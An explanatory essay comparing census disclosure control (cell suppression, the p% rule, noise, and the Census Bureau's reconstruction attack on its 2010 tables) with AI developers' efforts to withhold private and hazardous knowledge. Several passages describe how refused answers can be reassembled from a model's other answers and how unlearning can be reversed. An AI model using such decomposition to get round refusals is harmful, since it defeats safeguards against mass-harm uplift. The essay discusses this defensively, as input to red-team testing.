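# Lessons from census disclosure control for keeping hazardous knowledge out of model outputs

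## What agencies and AI developers try to withhold

Disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical agencies use to publish figures from confidential records without letting readers learn confidential facts about a particular person or firm. US agencies call it disclosure avoidance. An agency can withhold a figure (suppression), publish less detail, such as an age band instead of an exact age (coarsening), or randomly change values before release (perturbation, or noise).

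Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a similar problem. They train a model on an enormous body of text, some of it private and some of it helpful for building weapons, and then sell the public access to the model's answers. They have to make those answers useful while keeping the private and hazardous information out of them.

### Publishing neither everything nor nothing

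Title 13 of the US Code governs the census. Under section 9, which the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page reproduces, staff may not use people's answers for anything except statistics, let outsiders examine individual returns, or publish anything from which a reader could identify the data of a particular person or establishment. An employee who discloses such data faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. A 2026 order banned noise from the Bureau's publications, but these duties still stand, as the privacy researcher Desfontaines points out in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*.

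If the Census Bureau published nothing, it would keep every response confidential but fail at its job. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) explains that state totals decide how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, and that states redraw their voting districts using counts for single census blocks. The Bureau released about 150 billion statistics from the 2010 Census, many of them for blocks that had 29 residents on average. Before the 1850 Census, the government came close to publishing everything by having US Marshals post household returns in the town square. The marshals stopped to win people's cooperation, and agencies still worry that respondents who doubt the promise of confidentiality will answer inaccurately or not at all.

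No point between those extremes brings the risk to zero. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's guide for US agencies, accepts that any statistical release reveals something about the people in the data. Its standard is a very low risk of disclosure, including what a reader could learn by combining the release with other available data.

Disclosure control guards against what *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) calls a "data snooper", someone who has legitimate access to the published product and uses it in a way at odds with the agency's mission. Hackers who break into the agency's computers are a separate problem and require different remedies. Similarly, computer security deals with the theft of an AI model, while the counterpart of disclosure control deals with customers who type questions.

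### Three types of disclosure

Identity disclosure happens when someone works out which record belongs to a known person. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, gave the best-known example. A Massachusetts insurance body had given supposedly anonymous medical records to researchers and sold a copy to industry. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge for twenty dollars. Both files included ZIP code, birth date and gender, and the voter list also had names and addresses, so anyone holding both could match them and put names to medical histories.

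Attribute disclosure happens when someone learns a confidential fact about a person, whether or not they can identify that person's record. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, the primer chapter of the federal guide, illustrates this with a table of benefit recipients by county. County D has two recipients, and both receive between $40 and $59 a month. The table contains only counts, yet anyone who knows a recipient in county D can use it to learn that person's benefit to within $20. Social Security Administration rules forbid tables that narrow a benefit to an interval of less than $50. The county B figures also break this rule, since all 16 recipients there receive between $40 and $79. Merging B with D would leave the range at $40 to $79. Merging A with B and C with D satisfies the rule, but the table then has no separate figures for any of the four counties.

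Inferential disclosure happens when published statistics let someone guess a fact about a person with more confidence than before. If the statistics show that income closely tracks house price, and house prices are public, a stranger can estimate a homeowner's income. Agencies mostly tolerate this, and Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*. A major purpose of statistics is to show users how variables relate to each other, so an agency that treated every inference as a disclosure could release nothing. Such guesses are also often wrong about individuals. The US primer makes an exception for unusually close associations, where a statistical model fitted to the data can predict individual values well.

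Abowd and Hawes use an example about smoking to distinguish general findings from disclosures of a person's record. A study of 187,866 American men, published in 1954, linked cigarettes to death from lung cancer. From that finding, an insurer can infer that a smoker born in the 1980s runs a higher risk, and can charge him more. The inference may well hurt him, but it cannot have come from his record, because he was not alive when the researchers collected their data.

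On this view, the relevant difference is between what a reader could conclude with a person's record in the data and what the same reader could conclude without it. Differential privacy, the guarantee behind the 2020 Census, puts a numerical limit on that difference. A rule that limited everything a reader might learn about a person would also forbid publishing the finding that smoking causes cancer, because readers could use it to infer a smoker's cancer risk.

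### Measuring the risk

The simplest measure is uniqueness. A person is unique in the population if nobody else shares their values on the fields that an outsider is likely to know. According to Abowd and Hawes, 44% of people in the US are the only person of their sex and age in years on their census block, and in blocks with fewer than ten residents the share is over 95%. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, an analysis of 1990 census data, found that ZIP code, gender and full date of birth probably single out 87% of Americans. Other researchers later estimated 63%. At either figure, removing names is weak protection. Uniqueness within a survey file is less serious than uniqueness in the population, because a snooper who finds one matching record in a sample cannot be sure that nobody else in the country would match equally well.

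Sweeney turned the idea into a requirement for a whole file. A release has k-anonymity if nobody can distinguish any person's record from those of at least k − 1 others in it. In practice, agencies apply the test to the fields an outsider might know, and reach the required k by coarsening those fields or suppressing some values. With k = 5, a snooper who knows a person's age band and district can narrow the search to no fewer than five records.

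County D's two recipients look alike to someone who knows only a person's county, so k is 2. This hides which record belongs to whom, but it doesn't hide a fact that everyone in the group shares, such as the band of benefit, which is the same for both recipients.

Unlike uniqueness and k, which describe a file, the re-identification rate measures the success of an attack on it. Abowd and Hawes calculate it in stages. Suppose a snooper has a list of 1,000 named people and finds matching records for 400 of them. The putative rate is 40%. If 300 of those matches are correct, the confirmed rate is 30%, and the precision (correct matches as a share of claimed ones) is 75%. The snooper knows only the putative rate, but the agency can calculate the other two because it holds the true identities. Precision can be high even when the confirmed rate is low, in which case the snooper gets few matches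 but has good reason to trust them. The rates also depend on the quality of the outside list, so a failed attack with a poor list is weak evidence of safety.

### The risk-utility map

An agency cannot decide what to release by measuring risk alone, because options that lower risk also tend to lower utility, the value of the figures to legitimate users. Duncan and colleagues proposed plotting each option on a chart of disclosure risk against utility. Both are low if the agency releases nothing and high if it releases the original data. The chart does not determine how much risk is acceptable, so the agency sets a maximum as a matter of policy and then looks for the most useful option below it.

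An experiment with the 1993 Annual Housing Survey shows how such a chart can guide a choice. The statisticians Kim and Winkler added noise to a file of 64,998 records, then took 771 records with unusual characteristics from the original and tried to match them to their noisy versions. The original records served as about the best outside list a snooper could have. Duncan and colleagues used the share of correct matches as R and 1/(1 + λ²) as U, where λ² sets the amount of noise. U falls as averages computed from the noisy file become less reliable. As λ² rose from 0.0049 to 9, utility dropped from nearly 1 to 0.1, while the re-identification rate stayed between 10% and 17%. Above a λ² of about 0.2, adding more noise reduced the risk very little.

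The snooper's prior knowledge moves the points as well. Take a sample of n values with variance σ², to which the agency adds noise with variance λ². A user who wants the average gets a utility of

U = n / (σ² + λ²),

which is the inverse of the expected squared error. Duncan and colleagues define risk in the same way, as the inverse of the squared error in the snooper's guess about one target. If the snooper can tell which record is the target's, then

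R = 1 / λ²,

and the risk grows without limit as the noise shrinks. A snooper who cannot find the record has to fall back on the published average, and for a typical target

R = n / ((n + 1)σ² + λ²),

which stays close to 1/σ² even with no noise at all. In the paper's illustration the agency tolerates a risk of up to 5. Against a snooper who can locate the record it needs noise with a variance of 0.21. Against one who cannot, it can publish the values as they are. Anything that makes the target's record harder to locate is therefore worth a good deal of accuracy.

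The map's weakness is that it reduces usefulness to one number. Noise that barely changes a national average can make the count for a single block unusable, so an economist and an official drawing voting districts would plot the same release in different places. Duncan and colleagues advise tailoring the measures of both risk and usefulness to the situation.

### How content gets into a language model, and where a developer can act

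A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to estimate what comes next in a text. The weights start close to random. During training, software feeds in a passage, compares the model's estimate of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the estimate. It repeats this across trillions of words. Each document leaves many tiny adjustments that mix with those from every other document, and no step stores the document itself.

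Most of what a model learns this way is general patterns, but it also stores some passages almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that a model is therefore unlike a database. A developer can find and delete a document in the training data, but after training, nobody can locate the part of the weights that holds it and cleanly remove it. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the document, which is often prohibitively expensive.

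That leaves four places where a developer can act.

| Place | What a developer can do | Nearest practice in official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove documents before training | Altering or removing records before making any tables |
| Weights | Train the finished model further, to weaken particular knowledge or to make it refuse certain requests | None: an agency's records stay separate from its tables |
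| Outputs | Screen questions and answers, and block some of them | Withholding cells, or checking results before release |
| Access | Verify users, and reserve some abilities for approved ones | Secure research centres and licences |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the limits of two ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of models in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Filtering the training data also removes material that scientists and doctors need. Unlearning, which is further training meant to erase specific knowledge, may be reversible with modest effort. In mid-2025 developers relied more on safeguards that act once a model is in use, because they could implement and assess those more reliably.

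Changing a model's weights does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing unlearning methods mainly affect the decoder, the part of a model that converts its internal state into words, and leave the knowledge in the layers beneath. The argument rests on two bounds. The outputs can carry very little information about a secret if the decoder becomes insensitive to it. The amount in the internal state depends only on the underlying layers, and it stays above zero whatever happens to the decoder. This may make little practical difference when people can only type questions, but it matters a great deal when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a small dataset may be enough to bring "unlearned" abilities back.

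### Three kinds of content

How much these measures can achieve depends on what the developer wants to withhold. A fact about one person, such as a home address or a diagnosis, is closest to the census case. The developer can at least search the training data for documents that mention it, although the same fact may appear in many places and wordings.

A particular passage, such as a private email or a page of a novel, has fixed wording, so a developer can delete copies of it before training and use memorisation tests afterwards to check whether the model reproduces it. A passage may contain no personal facts, and deleting every passage that a filter recognises may still leave personal facts behind.

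Hazardous knowledge is general knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm, and it does not correspond to a single record. Bogen and colleagues contrast a specific scientific paper on designing novel viruses, which a developer can remove from the training data, with the general concept of how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model can piece together from many sources. They also note that a model might still draw something very like Spiderman even if a developer removed every copyrighted picture of him. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model might help with a dangerous synthesis by combining ordinary chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques, although neither subject is a problem by itself. Much of this knowledge is also dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, what a model learns about pathogens helps people develop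 vaccines.

In statisticians' terms, hazardous knowledge resembles the finding that smoking causes cancer, because it is a conclusion about the world that does not depend on any single record. Agencies designed disclosure control to avoid suppressing such conclusions, but a developer who withholds hazardous knowledge is trying to suppress them.

### Four questions for every case

Whether a method will work in a new setting depends on what the secret is, who the adversary is, what information the adversary can combine, and what legitimate users lose. Agencies already write down much of this. Hundepool and colleagues describe a "disclosure scenario", which states what information an intruder probably has and how the intruder would use it to identify someone. AI developers call their version threat modelling.

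For the Massachusetts medical file, the secret is a named patient's history, and the adversary is anyone who can buy a voter list for twenty dollars. Replacing birth dates with birth years would make it much harder to match the file to the list, but it would also hamper research on illness in the first weeks of life.

The answers are less clear-cut for a chatbot that knows a lot of biology. Developers try to withhold whatever would make someone better able to build a weapon than they would be with the resources they already have. Evaluators call this difference uplift. A novice and a trained biologist would need different help, and either could combine the model's answers with textbooks, published papers, other models, and the replies to a long series of innocent-looking questions. Withholding information first hinders people who work on vaccines and disease, because they ask many of the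 same questions.

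## Withheld cells in business statistics

Leaving a figure out of a table is the simplest form of disclosure control, and agencies have used it most for statistics about businesses. These usually come as magnitude tables, which Hundepool and colleagues define as tables where each cell is a sum over the respondents who belong in it, such as the turnover of all the bakeries in a county. A single large firm can account for nearly all of a cell in a magnitude table, whereas every respondent adds just one to a cell in a table of counts.

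The secret is also different. The agency has to prevent anyone from estimating a firm's figures too closely, rather than hide that the firm exists. Disneyland Resort is publicly known to be in Orange County, California, and the company itself puts its workforce there at roughly 36,000. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, argue that hiding every trace of such an employer would make the region's economic statistics meaningless.

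### Deciding which cells are too revealing

Agencies use three main rules to find sensitive cells, and each suits a different adversary.

The minimum-count rule, or threshold rule, requires each published cell to have a minimum number of contributors. If a cell has one contributor, the total is that firm's figure. If it has two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. Three is therefore the lowest useful minimum against an adversary who knows one contribution, and many agencies ask for more. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), a guide for British statisticians, applies the minimum to whole company groups, so five branches of one retailer count once. The rule counts contributors regardless of their size, so a single contributor can still account for almost all of the total in a cell with fifty.

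Under the dominance rule, a cell is sensitive if its n largest contributors make up more than k% of the total. The British guidance gives one firm with 75% and two firms with 90% as examples. The rule guards against an outsider who knows which firm is the largest and uses the published total to estimate its figure. If the firm accounts for 90 out of 100, that estimate is only 11% too high.

The p% rule is meant for a better-informed adversary, a competitor whose own figures are in the cell. Call the cell total T and the two largest contributions x₁ and x₂. The second-largest firm subtracts x₂ from T, and what remains is x₁ plus the contributions of all the small firms. Its estimate of x₁ is too high by exactly T − x₁ − x₂, so the cell is sensitive when

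T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) · x₁.

The agency only has to check whether the second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's figure too closely. No other single contributor can estimate it more closely, and if that figure is safe, the smaller firms' figures are too.

The British guidance gives the example of a cell with five people who earn £1,000, £70, £60, £50 and £40 a week, an average of £244. The person on £70 can multiply the average by five to get £1,220, subtract £70, and conclude that the top earner makes about £1,150, which is £150 too high. The agency withholds the cell if p is 20, because the error would have to be at least £200, but could publish it if p is 10, which requires an error of only £100. British agencies typically choose a p between 5 and 25.

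*Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the US federal guide, explains that the p% rule assumes a firm can estimate another firm's figure only to within 100% before publication, that is, somewhere between zero and twice the true value. An agency that thinks competitors know more can use the stricter pq rule, in which q is the percentage to which they can already estimate each other's figures. If the person on £70 could guess the three lowest earnings to within 50%, the error would shrink to at most £75, and the cell would fail even with p at 10.

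The same chapter gives an example in favor of the p% rule over a single dominance rule. Suppose an agency withholds any cell in which two firms have more than 85% of the total. If a cell contains one firm with sales of 100 and twenty firms with sales of 1, the top two have 84%, so the agency publishes it. If a second firm with sales of 100 is added, the top two have 91%, so the agency withholds it. But the best-placed competitor would overestimate the largest firm's sales by 19 in the first case and 20 in the second, so the disclosure risk is nearly the same.

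Agencies may announce which rule they use, but they keep the value of p secret. Suppose a reader knows that p is 20 and that the agency hides just enough of the table to leave a 20% margin of uncertainty on either side of each withheld total. If the published figures show that a withheld total lies between 80 and 120, the reader can conclude that it is 100.

### One withheld cell and its neighbours

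Once a rule has marked a cell as sensitive, the agency withholds it. This is primary suppression, and by itself it usually fails. Take a small table of sales:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Row B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Row C | 30 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 60 | 150 | 90 | 300 |

Suppose the 20 in row A is sensitive. If the agency removes only that figure, anyone can restore it from the row: 100 − 50 − 30 = 20. If the agency also removes the 50 beside it, the column still gives the answer: 60 − 10 − 30 = 20. It needs a second gap in the row and a second gap in the column, and each of these needs a partner of its own. The smallest pattern that works is a rectangle, for example the first two cells of rows A and B:

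| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | withheld | withheld | 30 | 100 |
| Row B | withheld | withheld | 50 | 100 |
| Row C | 30 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 60 | 150 | 90 | 300 |

The three additional gaps are complementary, or secondary, suppressions. None is sensitive, and the agency withholds them only to protect the 20.

A reader can still narrow down the sensitive figure, x. Its neighbour in row A must be 70 − x, the cell below it in column 1 must be 30 − x, and the remaining cell must therefore be 20 + x. Sales cannot be negative, so x is between 0 and 30, but the table gives no reason to prefer one value in that range to another.

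For a table with thousands of cells, agencies do this reasoning with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value a quantity can take under a set of linear equations and limits. The withheld cells are the unknowns, and the published sums are the equations. The program finds the minimum and maximum of each withheld cell, and the agency checks that both are far enough from the true value. If the true value is 20 and the agency wants a margin of 20% on either side, the interval must stretch at least from 16 to 24, so an interval of 0 to 30 passes. If the minimum and maximum are equal, a reader can calculate the withheld figure exactly.

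This check can miss a disclosure when two cells in the same row are withheld, because readers can still work out their sum. In row A, the withheld cells add up to 70. If the same company dominates both, 70 may be a close estimate of its combined sales. An agency can apply its sensitivity rule to such sums, but it needs the individual firms' responses, and standard auditing software uses only the table.

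### Why the gaps spread

The rectangle above hides figures that add up to 120, but the agency could have chosen others. Using columns 1 and 3 of rows A and C would hide only 90, and the sensitive cell could still be anywhere from 10 to 50. A program set to minimize the total value withheld would choose that rectangle. In a large publication, however, the same setting tends to remove many small cells, which may be the ones local users want. The programs also handle sensitive cells one at a time without revisiting earlier choices, so they withhold more than necessary. Finding the best pattern for a whole publication at once is computationally intractable for large tables.

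Tables also overlap. When the agency withholds a cell from a table of counties, it must also withhold that cell from every other table in which it appears, and it may have to withhold more cells in those tables to protect it. This can remove much of a dataset. According to Webb and colleagues, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million statistics in its Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which it compiles from the unemployment insurance records of more than 10 million workplaces.

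Even this may not be enough, because the Bureau is not the only publisher. The states collect the data and own their part of it, so there are 54 owners, and each can issue its own tables under its own laws. Webb and colleagues warn that one state's release, combined with the Bureau's, could undo the protection of another state's figures. This is an example of composition, in which releases that are harmless separately add up to a disclosure.

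### Filling in the gaps

Economists have long wanted complete figures from County Business Patterns, the Census Bureau's annual count of jobs by county and industry. Between 1975 and 2016 the Bureau withheld 55 to 70% of the most detailed cells, depending on the year, and gave a range instead, such as 0 to 19 or 20 to 99 employees. Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, used linear programming to fill the gaps, much as an agency would use it to check them. The estimates had to fall within the ranges and add up correctly from detailed industries to broader ones, and from counties to states to the nation. Each year's data covered 5 to 7 million combinations of place and industry and took about 20 minutes to process on Yale's computing cluster.

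Published totals can reveal a withheld figure, as they do for Autauga County, Alabama. In 2010 the county had 33 employees in agriculture and forestry, of whom 27 worked in forestry and logging. The only other branch was support services, for which the Bureau gave only a range of 0 to 19. Subtraction gives the number in support services as 33 − 27 = 6. By 2010 the Bureau was also adding noise, up to 2% in these two figures, but this only widens the result to between 4.7 and 7.3.

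Few cells are as exposed as that one. Usually, many sets of values satisfied all the sums, and the program chose the set closest to the midpoints of the ranges. Most estimates ended up exactly at the midpoint, where the program leaves a cell unless the sums require a different value. Eckert and colleagues had no access to the true figures and do not claim to have recovered them. Their work shows that ordinary researchers can run the agency's own calculation on a whole country's data, but it does not measure how often the result is right.

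In *Bayesian Multiscale Multiple Imputation with Implications to Data Confidentiality*, Holan, Toth and colleagues (2008) used only public data to estimate the missing values in 11 sets of published wage series from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics then compared the estimates with the confidential figures.

Besides the published totals, the method uses the fact that wages in an industry rarely jump from one quarter to the next. The researchers modelled each series as a level that drifts slowly. Their software drew values for the missing cells that fitted both the drift and every published total, re-estimated the drift from the completed series, and repeated this 10,000 times. They discarded the first 5,000 rounds and used the rest to estimate each missing figure and its margin of error.

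One of their examples has the same form as the small table above. For 2001, the Bureau had withheld the second and fourth quarters of two industry series, leaving a rectangle of four gaps. The published quarterly and annual totals alone allow the first cell to be anything from $0 to $100,937. With the history of the series added, the model's estimate was $47,043, with a 95% interval from $19,086 to $75,041, just over half as wide as the range from the totals.

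In six of the 11 data sets, at least a fifth of the estimates were within 1% of the true value. In five, at least half were within 2%, and in three, every estimate was within 5%. Where the Bureau had withheld two full years of two series, including the annual totals, the method had to forecast from the four earlier years, and none of its estimates came within 5%. Eleven data sets are too few to say what share of all withheld cells is vulnerable, but they show that a table can pass a check based on sums alone even when someone with a laptop can partly fill it in. Webb and colleagues make the more general criticism that cell suppression defends against a weak attacker, who can do linear algebra but has no outside data.

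### Why County Business Patterns moved to noise

The Census Bureau had already switched County Business Patterns from cell suppression to noise by then, starting with the figures for 2007. Its stated reason was that noise allows it to publish more data. Massell (2007), writing about the Bureau's experience, lists as one drawback of suppression that a table typically contains no explicit information about the withheld cells.

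The Census Bureau's *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* (2023) describes the new method as multiplicative noise. The Bureau multiplies each workplace's figures by a random factor before it makes any tables. The federal guide illustrates this with noise of about 10%. The Bureau randomly chooses whether to raise or lower a company's figures, then gives each of its workplaces a factor near 1.1 to raise them or near 0.9 to lower them. All of a company's workplaces move in the same direction because otherwise the errors would cancel out in the company's total and reveal it.

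The errors cancel out across companies. In a cell with a hundred companies of equal size, noise of 10% on each typically moves the total by about 1%. In a cell that one company dominates, nearly the full 10% remains, so the noise is largest in cells that would have failed the p% rule. A competitor that subtracts its own figure from the total gets an answer that is wrong by an unknown amount. Because the Bureau makes every table from the same altered records, the tables are consistent and the agency doesn't need to search for complementary cells to withhold.

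The Bureau still withheld some figures, and from 2017 it left out every cell with fewer than three workplaces. It is now evaluating alternatives to comply with the 2026 order that banned noise.

### Refusing a question and withholding a cell

If a language model refuses only the direct question, the answer can still be worked out from its other answers, as it can from a table with only one cell withheld. Suppose a model has learned the payroll of an office with three employees. It refuses to state one employee's salary, but when asked, it gives the other two salaries, 50 and 30, and the total, 100. A user can then subtract to find that the withheld salary is 20.

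Something similar can happen with hazardous knowledge. A model might refuse to explain a dangerous procedure from start to finish, but answer separate questions about the materials, the equipment and the usual reasons for failure. The developer would then have to consider what someone can work out from everything that is still available, as an agency does after every primary suppression.

The agency can find out exactly, because a table comes with a complete list of its cells and the sums that connect them. The 50 affects whether the 20 can be worked out because both are in row A, and software can follow every such link. General knowledge has no such list. A technical problem may have several solutions, each using different facts, and some of those facts may come from fields that look harmless, as in the Frontier Model Forum's chemistry example. Without a complete list of facts and the links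 between them, a developer cannot compute a set of complementary refusals or prove that a proposed set is sufficient.

The p% rule has no obvious counterpart either. An agency can say that a competitor's estimate is off by 15%, but no comparable scale measures how close someone is to a working procedure. A single missing step could make the procedure useless, or an experienced reader might fill in that step from memory.

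Another difference is who holds the neighbouring facts. In the small table, the agency is the only source of the other eight cells, so withholding three of them hides those three. Much of the information surrounding a hazardous procedure is already public, so people can still find it when a developer makes a model refuse to discuss it. Business statistics have a milder form of this problem, since company websites and public registers also help a snooper. This is one reason agencies try to allow for prior knowledge when they choose p.

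The comparison fits some kinds of content better than others. Facts about one person are sometimes related in known ways. For example, a salary is part of a payroll, and an age and a birthday together give a date of birth. A developer can list and block some of these combinations, but not nearly all. The idea of a neighbour barely applies to a particular passage of text, because the surrounding paragraphs do not determine the wording of a withheld one. Hazardous knowledge is the hardest case, because its parts help to explain each other in more ways than anyone can list.

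This approach would also withhold a lot of useful information. The Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds more than half of its detailed figures, even though software can identify which neighbouring cells need to be withheld. A developer who had to guess which related topics to withhold would probably refuse far too much in some areas and too little in others.

The most transferable practice is the attack itself. Holan and colleagues recommend that agencies use their attack on a table before releasing it, to find cells that readers could estimate too closely. A developer can likewise ask testers to reconstruct a refused answer from the answers that the model does give. If they succeed, the developer has found a gap to close. If they fail, the result is weaker than the agency's, because linear programming establishes what nobody could learn from the sums alone, while the testers may have missed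 a way to reconstruct the answer.

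## Rebuilding the 2010 Census from its published tables

Until 1990, suppression was also the main protection for the census of population. The Census Bureau then replaced it with household swapping, a form of noise, partly because users disliked the gaps in the tables and partly because, as Abowd and Hawes report, suppression did not fully prevent re-identification. Years after the 2010 Census, the Bureau's own researchers rebuilt much of the underlying file from the published tables that swapping was meant to protect.

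### How the Bureau protected the 2010 tables

Swapping exchanges the records of two households, so that each appears in the other's census block. In 2010 the Bureau was more likely to select households that stood out because they lived in a small block or differed from their neighbours. It then looked for a nearby household with the same numbers of adults and children. The Bureau keeps its definition of "nearby" secret. Suppose a Korean couple with one child changed places with a white couple with one child. Both blocks would keep the correct totals of adults and children, but their counts by race would change, and probably those by age too.

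Swapping produced a file with a record for each of 308,745,538 people. The Bureau treated this file as confidential but published tables made from it, for areas as small as one block, with no further protection. Its rules for publishing individual records (microdata) were much stricter. A public microdata file could include only a 10% sample and could not identify any area with fewer than 100,000 people.

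Both sets of rules were based on the assumption that totals reveal less than records. That is true when only a few totals are published, but the Bureau published about 150 billion figures from the 2010 Census, nearly 500 for each resident.

### Too many accurate answers

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that totals can reveal almost all of the data behind them. Their database holds a secret yes or no for each of n people. An attacker chooses groups of people at random and asks how many in each group have a yes, and the database's owner adds some error to every answer. If every error is well below √n, an algorithm can rebuild nearly the whole database from roughly n × (log n)² answers in a feasible time.

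The attacker looks for a database that fits all the answers. A candidate that is wrong about a large share of the people will typically miss the true count for a random group by an amount proportional to √n, where n is the number of people. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than that, some question will rule the candidate out, and only candidates that are almost entirely correct will survive. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes Dwork and Roth's textbook summary: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." With 10,000 people, for example, √n is 100, so an error of two or three in each answer is little protection against someone who can ask enough questions.

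The theorem is about random groups, but census tables use fixed categories such as sex and age, so it doesn't prove that a particular set of tables is unsafe. The only way to find out is to try to reconstruct the records from them.

### A block with three residents

Suppose an agency publishes four figures about a block with three residents: their median age is 30, their mean age is 40, one of them is under 18, and the mean age of the adults is 52. Without these figures, there are 234,136 possible combinations of ages, assuming ages are whole numbers from 0 to 110.

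| Published figure | What follows from it | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Median age 30 | The middle resident is 30 | 2,511 |
| Mean age 40 | The three ages add up to 120, so the youngest and oldest add up to 90 | 31 |
| One person under 18 | The youngest is at most 17 | 18 |
| Mean adult age 52 | The two adults' ages add up to 104, so the oldest is 74 | 1 |

The youngest must then be 90 − 74 = 16, so the residents are 16, 30 and 74, though the published figures include only one of those ages.

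Withholding the number of people under 18 would not have helped. If all three residents were adults, the mean adult age would equal the overall mean of 40. It is 52, so at least one resident must be a child, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2025) did the same for the entire country, using 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. The unknowns were the numbers of people of each type in each block, such as Black non-Hispanic women aged 30 to 34, and each published count gave an equation that those numbers had to satisfy. Commercial software then searched for whole numbers that satisfied all the equations. Economists had used a similar method to fill gaps in business statistics, but counts of people, unlike sales, must be whole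 numbers, which rules out many more solutions.

Some blocks can be reconstructed without software. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table gave the resident's race as white, another showed a white man aged 25 to 29, and a third showed that he was not Hispanic. Together, the tables revealed his record, which the Bureau would not have released as microdata.

A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 non-Hispanic residents, 12 Black and four white. A table of the white residents by sex and age showed a man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. A similar table covered the Black residents, and only one set of 16 records fitted all the tables. The block had just one man aged 67 to 69, so anyone who knew a man of that age living there could find out what race he had reported.

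Most of the block tables gave ages in bands. Combining the tables let the researchers sort people into 38 age groups: single years up to 21, bands of two to five years up to 84, and a last group for everyone older. Two tables fixed the exact number of males and females in each group, so only race and ethnicity (whether someone is Hispanic) were left to solve for at this level of detail.

### What "verifiably" means

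A set of records that fits the tables may still be wrong, because a different set might fit them too. The researchers therefore also calculated the largest share of records on which any two solutions for a block could differ. If that share is zero, only one solution exists, and anyone can prove this from the public tables without seeing the confidential file. The share was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, which had 97 million residents, so every record in them was verifiably reconstructed. These blocks held just under a third of the population because small blocks are easier to solve.

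In the rest of the country, the researchers could still put an upper limit on their error. At most 20.1% of all their records could differ from the swapped file in race or ethnicity.

An earlier version of the attack used two fewer tables and found a unique solution in only 65% of blocks. The two extra tables gave more detail on race and made the records of another 14.3 million people certain, which is an example of composition.

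The certainty applies only to the 38 age groups and to the swapped file. Of the reconstructed records, 91.9% agreed with people's original answers on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, but only 46.6% agreed when the exact age also had to match.

### From records to names

The reconstructed records have no names, so re-identifying people takes a separate step. A snooper matches the records to a list of named people by block, sex and age, then copies the race and ethnicity from each matching record to the list.

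The researchers tried this with two lists. They compiled the first from data that four companies were selling around 2010. Only 37% of its entries agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age group. They took the second from the census itself, leaving out race and ethnicity, to simulate a snooper with very accurate information. The first list produced 166 million matches, of which 41% had the right race and ethnicity. The second produced 268 million, of which 78% were right.

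The best-known result is about a smaller group of some 3.4 million people. Each lived in a block with only one solution, was the only person of their sex and age group there, and differed from the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 95% for this group, which is the precision of the matches. With the accurate list, the attack found matches for 2.4 million of these people and was right about 2.3 million of them.

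Swapping seems to explain why the others had no match. The researchers got the same 2.4 million matches when they used the swapped file in place of their reconstruction, but the original file matched all 3.4 million. Swapping therefore hid more than a quarter of this group from the attack and left the rest almost fully exposed.

### Many possible reconstructions

The first critics were responding to a broader claim that John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, made in a 2021 court declaration. He said an earlier version of the attack could re-identify as many as 179 million people, or 58% of the population.

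In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected that this figure came from one of a practically infinite number of possible reconstructions. His example was a census tract (an area containing many blocks) in Laramie County, Wyoming, with 13 Black non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 spread over nine blocks. The tract's tables showed that one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29, but the block tables gave only the age band. There are 308,880 ways to assign those ages to the 13 men, and all of them fit the published figures.

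Muralidhar then made ten reconstructions for all 338 men in that age band in the tract, and matched each to a hypothetical list of names. Every reconstruction looked successful, matching 76 to 81% of the men. But on average, two reconstructions gave the same name to the same record only 16% of the time, and no record got the same name in all ten. He argued that a snooper who noticed this would have no reason to trust any of the names.

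The Bureau answers that the reconstructions differ in exact age, which a snooper doesn't need. Someone who knows that a neighbour is 27 can look for a man aged 25 to 29. If the block has only one, the record shows his race whether the reconstruction lists him as 26 or 28. Abowd and colleagues had also calculated how much the solutions could differ. For 97 million people, the solutions could not differ at all when age was grouped into the 38 categories.

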